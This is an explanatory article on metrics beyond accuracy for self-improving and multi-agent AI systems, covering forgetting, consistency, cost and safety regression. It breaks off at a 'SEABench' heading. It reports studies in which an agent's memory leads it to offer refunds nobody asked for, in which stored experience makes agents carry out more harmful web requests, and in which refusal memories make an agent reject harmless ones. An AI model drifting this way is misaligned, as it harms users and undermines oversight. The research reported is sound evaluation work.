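# Metrics Beyond Accuracy for Self-Improving and Multi-Agent AI Systems

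## What an accuracy score assumes

Accuracy is the share of test items that an AI system gets right. A system that answers 160 of 200 questions correctly has an accuracy of 80%. Developers and buyers use accuracy to compare systems and to decide whether one is fit for a job. It works reasonably well for these purposes as long as the system does not change after the test and works alone.

Some systems do neither. A self-improving system's later behaviour depends on its own earlier outputs and the feedback they received. In a multi-agent system, several AI agents can affect what the others do or know. (An agent here is a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act, observe the result and repeat.) Researchers have proposed further measures for both: how much a system forgets while it learns, whether it becomes less safe, how much less varied its behaviour becomes, how much a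 change in one agent affects another, how often agents fail together, and whether the grading standard has changed.

### Three assumptions

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a benchmark (a standard test with a public ranking) as a measuring instrument, comparable to an intelligence test. The instrument marks each item and averages the marks. If f is the system, x a question, y the correct answer and ℓ the rule that turns an answer into an error, the average error over n items is

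R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

For accuracy, ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the accuracy is 1 − R̂. A user wants to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average error over all the cases that could come from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that together justify using R̂ as an estimate of R(f): the test items had no influence on the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The number needed can be calculated from the standard error. At 80% accuracy on 200 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%.

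A claim about a deployed system requires a good sample and three further conditions. The f in the formula must be the system that will run. The cases it meets, and the right answers to them, must not depend on what other agents do. And ℓ must be the same rule each time someone applies it. If any of these conditions fails, a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which uses automated driving as its example, poses the general question of which claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and with what assumptions.

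Suppose a shop's customer-service agent keeps notes on past conversations and passes its test in March. Over the spring, its notes come to link refunds with good ratings, and by June it offers refunds to customers who never asked for one. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) uses this case to illustrate how an agent's memory can cause it to misbehave without any attacker. The March score no longer describes the agent, although the underlying model and the product name are the same. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard benchmarks reset the agent's state before each task. The usual test would therefore also have missed the problem, because the reset erases the notes that cause it.

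A deployed model can change within hours. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described how it trains Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on records of which suggestions users accepted and rejected. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day at the time, and Cursor released new versions to users throughout the day. Each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. A model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. For the same number of opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions would be almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The accept rate counts only the suggestions a model makes, so a model that changes can also change which cases enter its own score.

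An accuracy score assumes that other agents do not matter, and this assumption fails when agents interact. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found in consultations with a selection of firms that few organisations deliberately build systems of connected agents. Their agents may still meet through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Suppose an assistant books each meeting into the first free slot and makes no errors when tested on an unchanging calendar. Two colleagues then each run a copy on the same live calendar. Both copies read Tuesday at ten as free before either writes to it, so they double-book the slot, even though each followed the procedure that the test marked as correct. This is what Reid and colleagues mean when they write that failures in such systems do not decompose across individual agents.

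An agent's performance depends on what its counterpart is like, as well as on whether it has one. According to *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026), an agent may appear cooperative with one counterpart and become exploitative or overly deferential with another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) explains that the reward for an action depends on other agents' decisions, so performance can degrade when their behaviour changes. An accuracy score from one pairing therefore may not hold when the agent has a different counterpart.

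The last assumption is that the scorer stays the same. An answer key does not change by itself, but many products have no answer key, so their makers use another language model to mark each conversation. Li (2026) observes in *Who Drifted* that the marking model usually runs on a vendor's servers, where an unannounced change to its version or scoring instructions can alter the marks even though the product has not changed. Such a change in a model's verdicts on identical material is called evaluator drift. If the average mark falls overnight from 0.82 to 0.76, the product may have got worse or the marking model may have drifted. A team that guesses wrong either withdraws a working product or leaves a real fault in place.

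### How a system changes itself

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) divides the parts of a self-improving system that can change into the model, its context (instructions and memory), its tools, and the architecture that connects them. Its definition is narrower than the one above because it requires that updates come from the agent's own experience, that they last, and that the agent has some way to explore or start learning on its own initiative. Cursor's Tab arguably fails the last requirement because engineers run its training, but it still breaks the assumption of a fixed system. For a test score, the important requirement is that updates last, because an agent that revises its plan halfway through a task and then forgets the revision is still the same agent the next day.

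The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Changing them is slower and more expensive than the alternatives, and nobody can read the result directly. The harness is everything around the model: instructions, memory, skills and control code. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that leave the weights alone and rewrite only the harness. One of them, ReasoningBank, turns finished tasks into short memory items and retrieves the most similar item when a new task arrives. GEPA rewrites a section of strategy advice in the prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every task. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the control code, and it keeps an edit only if accuracy rises on a validation set. A skill is a stored procedure, often code, that the agent can call again. Voyager,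 an agent that Gao and colleagues describe, builds a library of skills by trial and error in the game Minecraft.

A harness is convenient to test because testers can copy it. Chen and colleagues save a copy after every 50 training tasks and test each one on questions kept out of training. This measures performance at several points in training, whereas an ordinary benchmark measures it only once.

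In the lightest kind of change, the agent adjusts only how often it uses each answering strategy on a fixed menu. *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (Liu, 2026), a small single-author preprint, gives a simple example of the whole loop of act, judge and update. Its agent has 11 strategies, including "step by step" and "synthesis", and each strategy's weight is the probability that the agent picks it.

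1. Act. The agent draws a strategy according to the weights and writes an answer with it. It also writes an answer to the same task with a fixed baseline strategy.
2. Judge. A second model, the evaluator, compares the two answers and names the better one.
3. Update. If the drawn strategy won, the agent multiplies its weight by 1.08; if it lost, by 0.96. It then rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1, and the loop starts again.

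If two strategies start with weights of 0.5 each, one win moves the weights to about 0.52 and 0.48. Ten wins in a row for the same strategy move them to 0.68 and 0.32. After each win, the agent is also more likely to draw that strategy again, so it collects more evidence about the strategy it already favours and less about the other.

The agent is updated only on the evaluator's verdicts, so the loop raises accuracy only to the extent that those verdicts track correctness. An accuracy score also assumes that the system and the scorer stay fixed. When the evaluator is a model, both assumptions fail together, because a change in its verdicts also changes the agent.

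A paragraph of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of such loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The paragraph does not prescribe a way to measure that risk.

### Tools for describing strategy weights

A set of strategy weights is a probability distribution, meaning a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. An agent with weights (0.9, 0.1) uses its first strategy nine times in ten. Two standard quantities each measure how concentrated such a distribution is with a single number.

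Entropy measures the variety in a mix of strategies. It is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the weight of strategy i and a weight of zero contributes nothing. It ranges from 0, when one strategy has all the weight, to ln n, when n strategies share the weight equally.

The coefficient of variation, by contrast, rises as the weights concentrate. It is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and it ranges from 0 for equal weights up to √(n − 1). Liu uses it under the name Preference Collapse Index, as does *Contagion Networks* (2026), which applies it to groups of agents. The standard deviation here divides by n, not n − 1, and this version reproduces Liu's headline figure from the published weights. For (0.9, 0.1), the mean is 0.5 and both weights are 0.4 away from it, so the coefficient is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

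| Strategy weights | Entropy | Coefficient of variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

In the last two rows, (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) is more concentrated than (0.5, 0.5, 0) by the coefficient of variation but less concentrated by entropy, because it still uses all three strategies while (0.5, 0.5, 0) has lost one. Entropy or the weights themselves are more useful to a tester who cares about strategies disappearing. The coefficient of variation can also mislead because its maximum, √(n − 1), grows with the number of strategies. A value of 0.8 is close to the maximum of 1 for two strategies but about a quarter of the maximum for eleven.

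Neither number can compare two agents, or one agent at two dates. Weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same entropy and the same coefficient of variation, yet they describe opposite habits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) fills that gap. Average the two distributions p and q to get a midpoint m, and then

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½[H(p) + H(q)].

For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint is (0.7, 0.3) and the JSD is 0.611 − ½(0.325 + 0.693) = 0.102. For the two opposite habits it is 0.368. Identical distributions give 0, and distributions with no strategy in common give the maximum, ln 2, or about 0.693. *EPC* (2026), a proposed measurement protocol for agents of this kind, specifies base e, which the figures here use. In base 2, the maximum is 1 and the 0.102 becomes 0.147. Some software returns the square root of the JSD instead, which would turn the 0.102 into 0.319. A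 reported JSD is therefore nearly impossible to interpret unless the report states the logarithm's base and whether the square root was taken.

All of these describe habits, and a narrow habit may be good. If the first strategy is the best one for every task, weights of (0.9, 0.1) are better than (0.5, 0.5).

### Two systems at 80%

Two hypothetical systems answer customers' questions for the same shop. Each system has three agents. The test has 50 questions about refunds and 50 about deliveries, and the table shows how many each agent gets right.

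| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First version: refunds, deliveries | 40, 40 | 48, 32 |
| Latest version: refunds, deliveries | 40, 40 | 32, 48 |
| Accuracy of both versions | 80% | 80% |

Every agent in both systems scores 80% at both dates, but each agent in System B now gets wrong at least 16 refund questions it used to get right, and gets right at least 16 delivery questions it used to get wrong. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an aggregate score can hide such offsetting changes, and proposes reporting the share of cases that improved and the share that got worse after each update. For System B, each share is at least 16%. If nine in ten customers ask about refunds, System B now answers about 67% of customer questions correctly, while System A still answers 80%.

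The systems also differ in how their agents' mistakes overlap. In System A the mistakes are independent, so one agent's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. In System B all three agents fail on the same 20 questions. If the shop takes a majority vote, System A gets the answer right whenever at least two agents do, which happens on 89.6% of questions (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). System B stays at 80%, the same as using one agent.

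The ranking reverses if the shop arranges the agents in a chain, where each handles one stage of a request and all three must succeed. System A then completes 51.2% of requests (0.8³), compared with 80% for System B. Whether shared errors do harm depends on how the agents are connected, and a list of individual accuracies doesn't show those connections or how much the agents' errors overlap.

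## Learning, forgetting and consistency over time

In the example above, System B went from being good at refunds to being good at deliveries while its overall accuracy stayed at 80%. To detect a change like that, a tester needs a table of scores for each kind of task on several dates. The usual measures of learning and forgetting are sums and differences of the scores in that table.

### A table of scores over time

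Chen and colleagues call a set of similar tasks a family. In their test, a self-improving system trains on a block of tasks from each family in turn. After each block, they save a snapshot of the system and test it on every family, including those it has not yet trained on. A[t,k] is the percentage score on family k of the snapshot saved at checkpoint t. The starting score Bₖ is A[0,k], measured before any training.

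Suppose there are three families and the system starts at 50 on each.

| Snapshot | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start (B) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After training on family 1 | 70 | 48 | 50 |
| After training on family 2 | 62 | 72 | 47 |
| After training on family 3 | 58 | 66 | 75 |

Five measures can be computed from this table. T is the last checkpoint, and τₖ is the checkpoint at the end of family k's block.

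- **Terminal advantage** is the mean of A[T,k] − Bₖ over the families. Here it is (8 + 16 + 25) / 3 = 16.3 points.
- **Average advantage** takes the same gap at every checkpoint after the start. The three rows give 6.0, 10.3 and 16.3, so the average is 10.9.
- **Plasticity** is the gain on each family at the end of its own block, A[τₖ,k] − Bₖ. The gains are 20, 22 and 25, with a mean of 22.3.
- **Interference** is how far a family falls below its starting score before its own block begins. Family 2 loses 2 points. Family 3 loses 0 and then 3, or 1.5 on average. Family 1 comes first and counts as 0, so the mean is 1.2.
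- **Forgetting** is the fall from the end of a family's block to the end of the run, A[τₖ,k] − A[T,k]. The falls are 12, 6 and 0, with a mean of 6.

A report that gave only the final average would show the system's 16.3-point gain but omit that it had once been 12 points better on family 1.

Terminal advantage equals plasticity minus forgetting because the score at the end of the block cancels out:

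A[T,k] − Bₖ = (A[τₖ,k] − Bₖ) − (A[τₖ,k] − A[T,k]).

Averaged over the families, this is 16.3 = 22.3 − 6. Interference is not a separate term because the score at the end of a family's block already reflects any initial loss the system had to recover.

Terminal advantage equals plasticity minus forgetting only if forgetting is allowed to be negative. Chen and colleagues instead count forgetting as zero when the score on a task family improves after its block. In one of their runs, the score on a family of science tasks was 4.7 points above the start when its block ended and 7.5 points above at the end of the run. Forgetting is 0 by their definition, so plasticity minus forgetting is 4.7, which is 2.8 points less than the terminal advantage of 7.5.

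The average also makes forgetting look lower in short runs, because it includes the last family. Forgetting for that family is always zero, since the system has had no time to forget it. In the example, mean forgetting is 6 over all three families but 9 over the first two.

### Forgetting in three kinds of harness

Chen and colleagues ran ReasoningBank, GEPA and Meta-Harness, the three harness-rewriting systems introduced above, on four streams of tasks from three benchmarks. In BIRD, the agent turns questions into database queries. In BFCL, it handles a user's requests by calling software functions, and in ScienceWorld it carries out experiments in a text-based simulator. The streams were made up of blocks of 50 training tasks each. The researchers tested every snapshot on 50 held-out questions per family (90 for ScienceWorld) and repeated each question eight times. All three systems used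 Gemini 3.6 Flash. Their only feedback was whether each training task had succeeded, and they received no signal when a new block began.

These are the averages over the four streams, in percentage points. Stability is the negative of the sum of interference and forgetting, so a number further below zero means a larger loss.

| System | Terminal advantage | Average advantage | Plasticity | Stability |
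| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReasoningBank | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 | −1.9 |
| GEPA | 3.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | −4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −2.1 |

GEPA learned the most and also forgot the most. It attaches its strategy advice to every task, so a rule written for one task family applies to all of them. The clearest case is a stream of two families with nearly identical requests. In BFCL-Miss, the user leaves out a necessary detail and the agent should ask for it. In BFCL-Base, the user supplies everything and needless questions lower the score. After training on BFCL-Miss, GEPA's agent asked for clarification in 29.8% of that family's test runs, and its accuracy there was 15.5 points above the start. GEPA then trained on BFCL-Base and rewrote the advice. Afterward, the agent asked for clarification in only 11.2% of BFCL-Miss runs, and its accuracy gain on that family fell from 15.5 points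 to 2.5. The terminal advantage for the stream was still a respectable 4.5.

Space in the prompt also affects forgetting. When the function-calling tasks arrived in the longest stream, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice (3,386 characters) into one (1,034 characters). By the end of the run, a 4-point gain on one of the databases had disappeared. In a different stream, GEPA added new sections while keeping all six of its old ScienceWorld sections word for word, and it forgot nothing. Chen and colleagues could not rely on GEPA to preserve old sections this way.

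The same shared advice explains interference. After GEPA trained on database tasks, its prompt instructed the agent to explore the available data before acting. On BFCL-Miss, where the agent should have asked the user a question instead, its score fell 6.8 points below its starting level before any training on that kind of task.

ReasoningBank stores its memories separately, so new ones do not overwrite old ones, and it forgot nothing when the families came from different benchmarks. But it retrieves memories by similarity, which cannot separate BFCL-Miss from BFCL-Base. At the end of the two-family stream, 52% of BFCL-Miss test runs received a memory from BFCL-Base, where the right behaviour is the opposite. The gain on BFCL-Miss shrank from 12.5 points to 4.5.

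Across the 12 combinations of system and stream, higher plasticity went with lower stability, and Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods trade one for the other. The mechanisms above make this plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Both measures use the score at the end of a block, so a score that is high by chance raises plasticity and forgetting together. A system that learns nothing also has little to forget, which can contribute to the correlation.

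### Luck and task order

Some measured forgetting is due to chance. With 50 questions repeated eight times, each cell of the table is based on 400 attempts. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is at most √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 2.4 points, for one cell and about 3.5 points for the difference between two snapshots. The 13-point fall on BFCL-Miss is far larger than that. The gap between ReasoningBank's average stability of −1.9 and Meta-Harness's −2.1 is much too small to rank them. The unchanged starting harness itself scored 52.5, 50.8 and 50.7 on the same BIRD family in three different streams.

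Counting improvements as zero makes this worse, because only the falls count. If a system's true score does not change, but the difference between two tests varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the metric will show about 1.4 points of forgetting on average.

Lin and colleagues measured this background with EvoPathBench, a benchmark that puts agents in a simulated market combining real trading records with generated data. Each agent has five learning episodes, and the testers copy its stored memories or skills before the first episode and after each of the five. To test retention, they give the agent two episodes in one type of market, followed by a held-out test episode. The agent then learns from three episodes in other types of market and repeats the same test. One of the ten configurations stores nothing between episodes, so it has nothing to forget, but its score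 still fell in 23.6% of the retests. Its average change was close to zero (−0.082 in the benchmark's score units), but its average loss, with gains counted as zero, was 0.926. Lin and colleagues therefore subtract this loss from the losses of the other nine configurations, a correction any tester could easily copy.

With the correction, most of the methods lost less than the configuration that learned nothing. SkillOpt, one of five methods that build up written skills, was the exception. Its score fell in 20.8% of retests, slightly less often than the baseline's, but its mean loss was 1.454, and its worst tenth of retests lost 12.7 on average, compared with 7.5 for the baseline. A buyer who looked only at how often scores fell would miss the size of these losses. Multiplying the frequency of falls by their average size should give the mean loss, but for SkillOpt the published figures give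 1.17. They were probably averaged in different ways, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact values.

Task order also affects results separately. Chen and colleagues ran the four task families of their longest stream in blocks and then mixed at random. GEPA's terminal advantage fell from 5.8 points with blocks to 0.9 with mixing, while Meta-Harness's rose from 0.8 to 1.9 and ReasoningBank's changed little (2.8 and 2.3). GEPA's drop is surprising, because mixing old and new tasks is a standard remedy for forgetting when developers train a model's weights. In the mixed run, GEPA's tasks competed for the same prompt throughout, and both database families ended below their starting scores.

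Making eight attempts per question reduces the effect of chance when testing a snapshot, but not during learning, where one odd early success can lead to a different rule and then to a different prompt. Chen and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated learning runs, so chance during learning could explain part of the difference between blocked and mixed training. Separating the effect of chance from that of training order takes several runs with the same order and then several with the order shuffled.

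### When more optimisation makes a system worse

A system can also get worse while it works on a single task. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) at Massachusetts General Hospital studied Pythia, a system that rewrites its own prompt to detect symptoms in doctors' notes, in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*. Pythia classifies a set of notes, and other agents explain each error. It then rewrites the prompt to reduce whichever kind of error, missed cases or false alarms, still exceeds a preset limit, starting with missed cases if both do, and repeats the process. Cagan and colleagues ran seven rounds for each of three symptoms, with 200 notes for development and 200 for validation.

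They scored the results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged notes that mention the symptom) and sensitivity (the share of notes mentioning the symptom that were flagged). F1 runs from 0 to 1.

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, round 1 | F1, round 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |

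For brain fog, sensitivity swung between 1 and 0 from round to round. A prompt that flagged too much led to a stricter one that missed every case, and the next correction overshot again. In rounds 3 and 6 the system found no brain fog, yet its accuracy was 95% to 97%. Accuracy can be that high because only 6 of the 200 notes (3%) were brain fog cases, so a system that flags nothing is right about the other 194.

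Six notes are also very few to base a finding on, since each one moves sensitivity by 17 percentage points. Moderate swings would be unremarkable, but a swing from detecting all six to detecting none is hard to attribute to chance. F1 fell by 64% for the rarest symptom, 17% for the middle one and 45% for the most common, which does not fit Cagan and colleagues' claim that the damage grows as the symptom gets rarer. For shortness of breath, round 6 had the best score on the validation notes, 0.76, one round before the drop to 0.41, so whether self-improvement appears to succeed there depends on the round at which someone stops.

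Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that monitored the scores and redirected the system when a round brought no improvement. On brain fog, this gave the best development score of any setting, 0.47, but a validation score of 0. The group's plain-language account, Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), says the guiding agent made the swings worse. In the paper, the agent made them smaller on the development notes but overfitted to those notes. The second remedy was to run all seven rounds and keep the prompt with the best development score. This prevented the collapse, and the paper reports that the selected prompt beat an expert word list on brain fog by 331%, with an F1 of 0.25 against 0.058. The word list had flagged every note.

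For all three symptoms, the selected prompt came from round 1. The remedy worked by discarding everything the system did afterwards.

Other safeguards against bad updates work similarly. With its validation check, Meta-Harness looked almost perfectly stable on two of the four streams, where it rejected at least half of the proposed edits. When Chen and colleagues removed the check, stability on those streams fell from −0.3 to −3.1 and from −0.5 to −5.5. Lin and colleagues compared updates with and without such checks, then tested every candidate on unseen episodes. The checks halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from 0 to 16.5%. Validation agreed with the later test about 56% of the time with or without the checks, so they did not make it better at predicting which updates would help. A good stability score should therefore be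 reported with the share of rejected updates, because otherwise a system that hardly changes looks like one that has learned to change safely.

### Succeeding every time

The scores so far are averages over attempts, while pass@k and pass^k describe the extremes. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits work where someone can check several answers and keep the best. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. It suits work where every attempt needs to succeed, such as processing refunds, since a failed refund lets the customer down even if a second attempt would probably have worked.

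An agent that succeeds with probability 0.9 on each independent attempt has a practically 100% chance (1 − 0.1⁸) of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, but a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding all eight times.

This arithmetic applies to a single task. An agent with 90% accuracy over a whole test may behave differently, depending on how its failures are spread across tasks. In the example below, two agents each attempt the same ten tasks eight times.

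| | Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on nine tasks, never on the tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight | about 100% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The last row uses outcome consistency, one of twelve measures that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. It is the mean of (2p̂ₜ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ₜ is the share of successful attempts on task t. It is 1 when the attempts on each task either all succeed or all fail, and 0 when exactly half the attempts on each task succeed. An agent that fails every attempt also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

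It is also biased upward when there are few attempts. With K attempts at a task whose true success rate is p, the expected value is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. When p = 0.5, five attempts give 0.2 on average instead of 0.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench that an earlier check had found free of errors. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones, or more so. An overall reliability score, which also covers factors such as rephrased instructions and the agent's confidence in its answers, rose only a little over 24 months of releases, with a moderate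 rise on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The study used only two benchmarks with one harness each, so other harnesses might do better.

The models in that study did not learn between attempts. With a self-improving system, testers have to start each attempt from a copy of the same snapshot, because learning from one attempt would change the agent before the next. They can then fill the table A[t,k] with the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts instead of accuracy. This chance can fall even when accuracy rises. Suppose a system always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. After an update, it succeeds 85% of the time on every task. Accuracy has risen by 5 percentage points, but the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts has fallen from 80% to 27%.

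### How fast a system learns and what it costs

Plasticity measures how much a system gained during its block but not how quickly. The adaptation rate divides the gain by the number of tasks it took:

(A[t₂,k] − A[t₁,k]) / (t₂ − t₁).

GEPA gained 15.5 points on BFCL-Miss over 50 training tasks, or 0.31 points per task. Chen and colleagues saved a snapshot only every 50 tasks, so this average could reflect steady learning or a gain made entirely in the first five tasks. Lin and colleagues test after every episode, which distinguishes the two but requires many more test runs.

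An agent that already scores near 100% can still learn to do the same work with less effort. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks both success and tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes and the usual unit of its cost. In the main sequence, an agent does the same task three times and then two variants with different details, such as another file name or website. Five agents did the 12 easy tasks. The table gives mean token use in thousands.

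| Agent | 1st run | 2nd run | 3rd run | 1st variant | 2nd variant | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenericAgent | 199 | 79 | 64 | 96 | 140 | 95.0% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,059 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | 96.7% |
| Hermes | 356 | 271 | 227 | 234 | 299 | 65.0% |
| Claude Code | 252 | 94 | 100 | 172 | 105 | 91.7% |
| Codex | 129 | 116 | 115 | 107 | 158 | 85.0% |

GenericAgent and OpenClaw have almost the same success rate, but by the third run OpenClaw uses about 18 times as many tokens. GenericAgent cut its token use by 68% over the three runs, and nearly nine-tenths of that saving came in the second run. Part of the saving was specific to the exact task it had repeated, since on the second variant it used only 30% fewer tokens than on its first run.

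Jiang and colleagues describe OpenClaw as a case of "pseudo-evolution", in which an agent completes its tasks without learning from them. Its mean token use fell by 41% between the first and third runs, but they base their reading on the median task, where the change was close to zero. A few tasks with very high token use may therefore explain the fall in the mean. Better evidence for their view comes from a test that put three unrelated tasks between the original task and a variant of it. On the variant, OpenClaw's median token use was 22.2% higher than before, whereas GenericAgent's was 29.2% lower. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenClaw sometimes memorised the answer to a repeated task, which does not help when the details change.

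Their stability figures need more careful reading. They define stability as the change in token use after interference, but the figures they report compare the second run with the third and the first variant with the second, with no unrelated tasks in between. GenericAgent's −19.3% on repeated tasks counts as the worst result of the five, although it is a further saving in tokens. The comparison between agents is also uneven, because Codex ran on a different model from the other four and three of the five agents had a 15-minute time limit.

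An agent may have a low adaptation rate because it was already efficient at the start. Codex saved just 10% over three runs, but it started with the lowest token use of the five agents. The rate can be interpreted only alongside the agent's initial token use.

Learning uses extra resources, and the simplest way to measure this is the extra resources used per unit of improvement. Lin and colleagues use the inverse, dividing the gain over the configuration that stores nothing by the extra tokens in millions. SkillOpt gained 0.551 for 36.3 million extra tokens, or 0.0152 per million. SkillBoost, which shares several authors with the benchmark, had the largest gain, 0.802 for 86.8 million extra tokens, or 0.0092 per million. Its additional gain of 0.251 over SkillOpt required another 50.5 million tokens, which is about a third of SkillOpt's rate. Whether the larger gain justifies the extra tokens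 depends on how much the buyer values a unit of improvement.

Of the extra tokens SkillOpt used for learning, 2.8 million went to the model calls that wrote and revised its skills. The rest went to running tasks and checking proposed updates, so counting only the writing and revision calls would underestimate the tokens used for learning by a factor of 13.

The ratio of gain to extra tokens is also misleading when a method does harm. SkillGrad and a method that feeds the agent its recent history had similar losses, of −0.081 and −0.084. The second method used nearly four times as many extra tokens, but its ratio looks better (−0.0008 against −0.0029) because dividing a loss by a larger number brings it closer to zero. For methods with no gain, the change in performance and the extra tokens have to be reported separately.

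Learning can reduce a deployed system's total token use if later tasks then require fewer tokens. If learning uses 2 million tokens and saves 40,000 on each later task, the system breaks even after 50 tasks. If it forgets what it learned after 30 tasks, it saves only 1.2 million tokens, so measures of efficiency should account for forgetting, as should measures of quality.

### When forgetting is useful

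One objection to this is that a system should forget some things. If a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, an agent that still applies the old rule is wrong, even though it has retained what it learned.

The objection is right about the test, because A[t,k] assumes that the correct answers for family k stay the same. Suppose the agent's score on old refund questions falls from 90 to 20 after the change. That counts as 70 points of forgetting under the old answer key, but the same replies might have risen from 10 to 85 under the new one. Evaluators can fix this by updating the answer key when the world changes and measuring forgetting only on questions whose answers still hold. If the agent has also stopped checking order numbers, which the new policy still requires, its score on those questions will fall because of a real loss.

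Terminal advantage weights all families equally, which is not always appropriate. For example, a shop that has closed one of its services no longer needs the system to answer questions about it. In the three-family example, dropping family 1 raises the terminal advantage from 16.3 to 20.5. If family 1 instead makes up 60% of future work, family 2 30% and family 3 10%, the weighted figure is 12.1. Evaluators should fix these weights before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to treat whatever the system forgot as unimportant.

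The objection does not justify the losses Chen and colleagues found, because the agent still had users who leave out a detail after users who supply everything arrived. It needed both rules and a way to tell which one applied, but GEPA replaced one rule with the other.

Lin and colleagues tested how agents adapt when the world changes. In a third of their streams, the agent learns a market relationship over three episodes, and the relationship then changes for the last two. They score the agent on an unseen episode under the new relationship, so giving up the old rule counts in its favour. A memory method that did worse than the baseline on ordinary new tasks had the highest average gain after two lessons, 0.716. SkillBoost, the best learner overall, gained 0.284. None of the gains was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the experiments did not show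 that the methods that forgot things could reliably replace an outdated rule with a new one.

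## Loss of safety during self-improvement

A self-improving system can get better at its work while becoming more dangerous. Safety regression is the change in a system's violation rate between a snapshot from before it adapted and one from after, measured on the same tests. If a system attempts n tests and breaks a safety rule on v of them, its violation rate is V = v/n, and

safety regression = V(after) − V(before).

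Like forgetting, this is a difference between two snapshots, so a single test cannot show it.

### Unsafe from the start, or less safe than before

Reports of safety regression should give the rates of unsafe behavior before and after self-improvement, not only the change, because a system can be unsafe without having regressed. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents carried out harmful requests in a web browser, before and after they had stored experience from harmless tasks. The rate rose from 17% to 23% for an agent built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 65% to 77% for one built on the small model Qwen3-8B. The Qwen agent's rate rose more in percentage points (12 against 6), but the Claude agent's rose more relative to its starting rate (35% against 18%). Even after this increase, the Claude agent was far safer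 than the Qwen agent had been at the start.

Violations can also rise because the system completes more tasks. Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks. Before adapting, it finishes 40 and breaks a rule in 8 of those; afterwards, it finishes 60 and breaks a rule in 12. Its violation rate per attempt has risen from 8% to 12%, but its rate per completed task is 20% both times. The four extra violations still matter to the people they affect, but they don't show that the agent has become more careless. To check whether it has, testers can compare violations on only the tasks it finished both before and after adapting. If violations rose on those tasks too, extra completions can't be the whole explanation.

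Zhao and colleagues' annotators examined cases where stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of the cases on household tasks and 0% to 17% on browser tasks, depending on the model, the memory had mainly restored the output format that the agent needed to finish the task. In the rest, the memory supplied steps that were harmless where the agent learned them, such as lighting a stove, and the agent followed them when it should have refused.

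An agent can also lower the rate per attempt by refusing everything. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusals, the agent carried out fewer harmful requests but also fewer harmless ones.

### SEABench

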